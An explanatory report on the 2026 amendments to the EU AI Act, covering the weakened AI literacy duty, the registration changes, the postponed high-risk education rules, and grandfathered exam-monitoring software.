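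### The compromise of May 2026

IMCO and LIBE did not follow CULT on AI literacy and took a middle position in their report of 19 March, by the rapporteurs Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara (European Parliament, 2026). Parliament adopted the report on 26 March. The adopted text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), keeps a duty on companies, but only to "support" their staff's AI literacy. Parliament deleted the Commission's remarks about compliance work and wanted the Commission to promote AI literacy among the wider population.

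Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached an agreement on 6 May, and the member states' representatives confirmed it a week later. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps the duty on companies, restores the remarks about compliance work and omits the task concerning the wider population.

Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, in a resolution that again lists CULT's opinion (European Parliament). The Council approved the changes later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and they took effect on 27 July 2026.

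The new Article 4, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission and the member states must help providers and deployers, especially smaller companies, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, is to recommend common objectives.

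A school that uses a chatbot to write to parents must therefore still take some steps to train its staff. It could offer a short course without checking whether staff had learned enough. The change is smaller than the Commission wanted, and the old duty already required only best efforts.

Enforcement may even become stricter for some large companies. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, the revision allows fines for breaches of any applicable provision, which, as worded, includes Article 4.

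The outcome on registration was closer to what CULT's side wanted. Providers that consider a listed system not to be high-risk must still register it and name the exception they rely on, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons.

### The rules in December 2026

| Provision | Applies from | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Weaker duty since 27 July 2026 |
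| Ban on inferring emotions in education (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | None |
| Disclosure of deepfakes and published text (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | None |
| High-risk uses in education (Annex III, point 3) | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission issued guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that do not sign the voluntary code of practice on labelling must show by other adequate means that they comply, according to the Commission.

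The main official reason for postponing the high-risk rules was a lack of technical standards, which tell providers in detail how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, according to Tristan Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service.

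Some exam monitoring software may stay exempt from the high-risk rules after 2 December 2027. The rules do not apply to a product put on the market before that date, including copies sold later, unless the provider significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A state university may count as a public authority, but a private one probably does not, so it could keep using an old product that nobody has had to check for bias under the AI Act.
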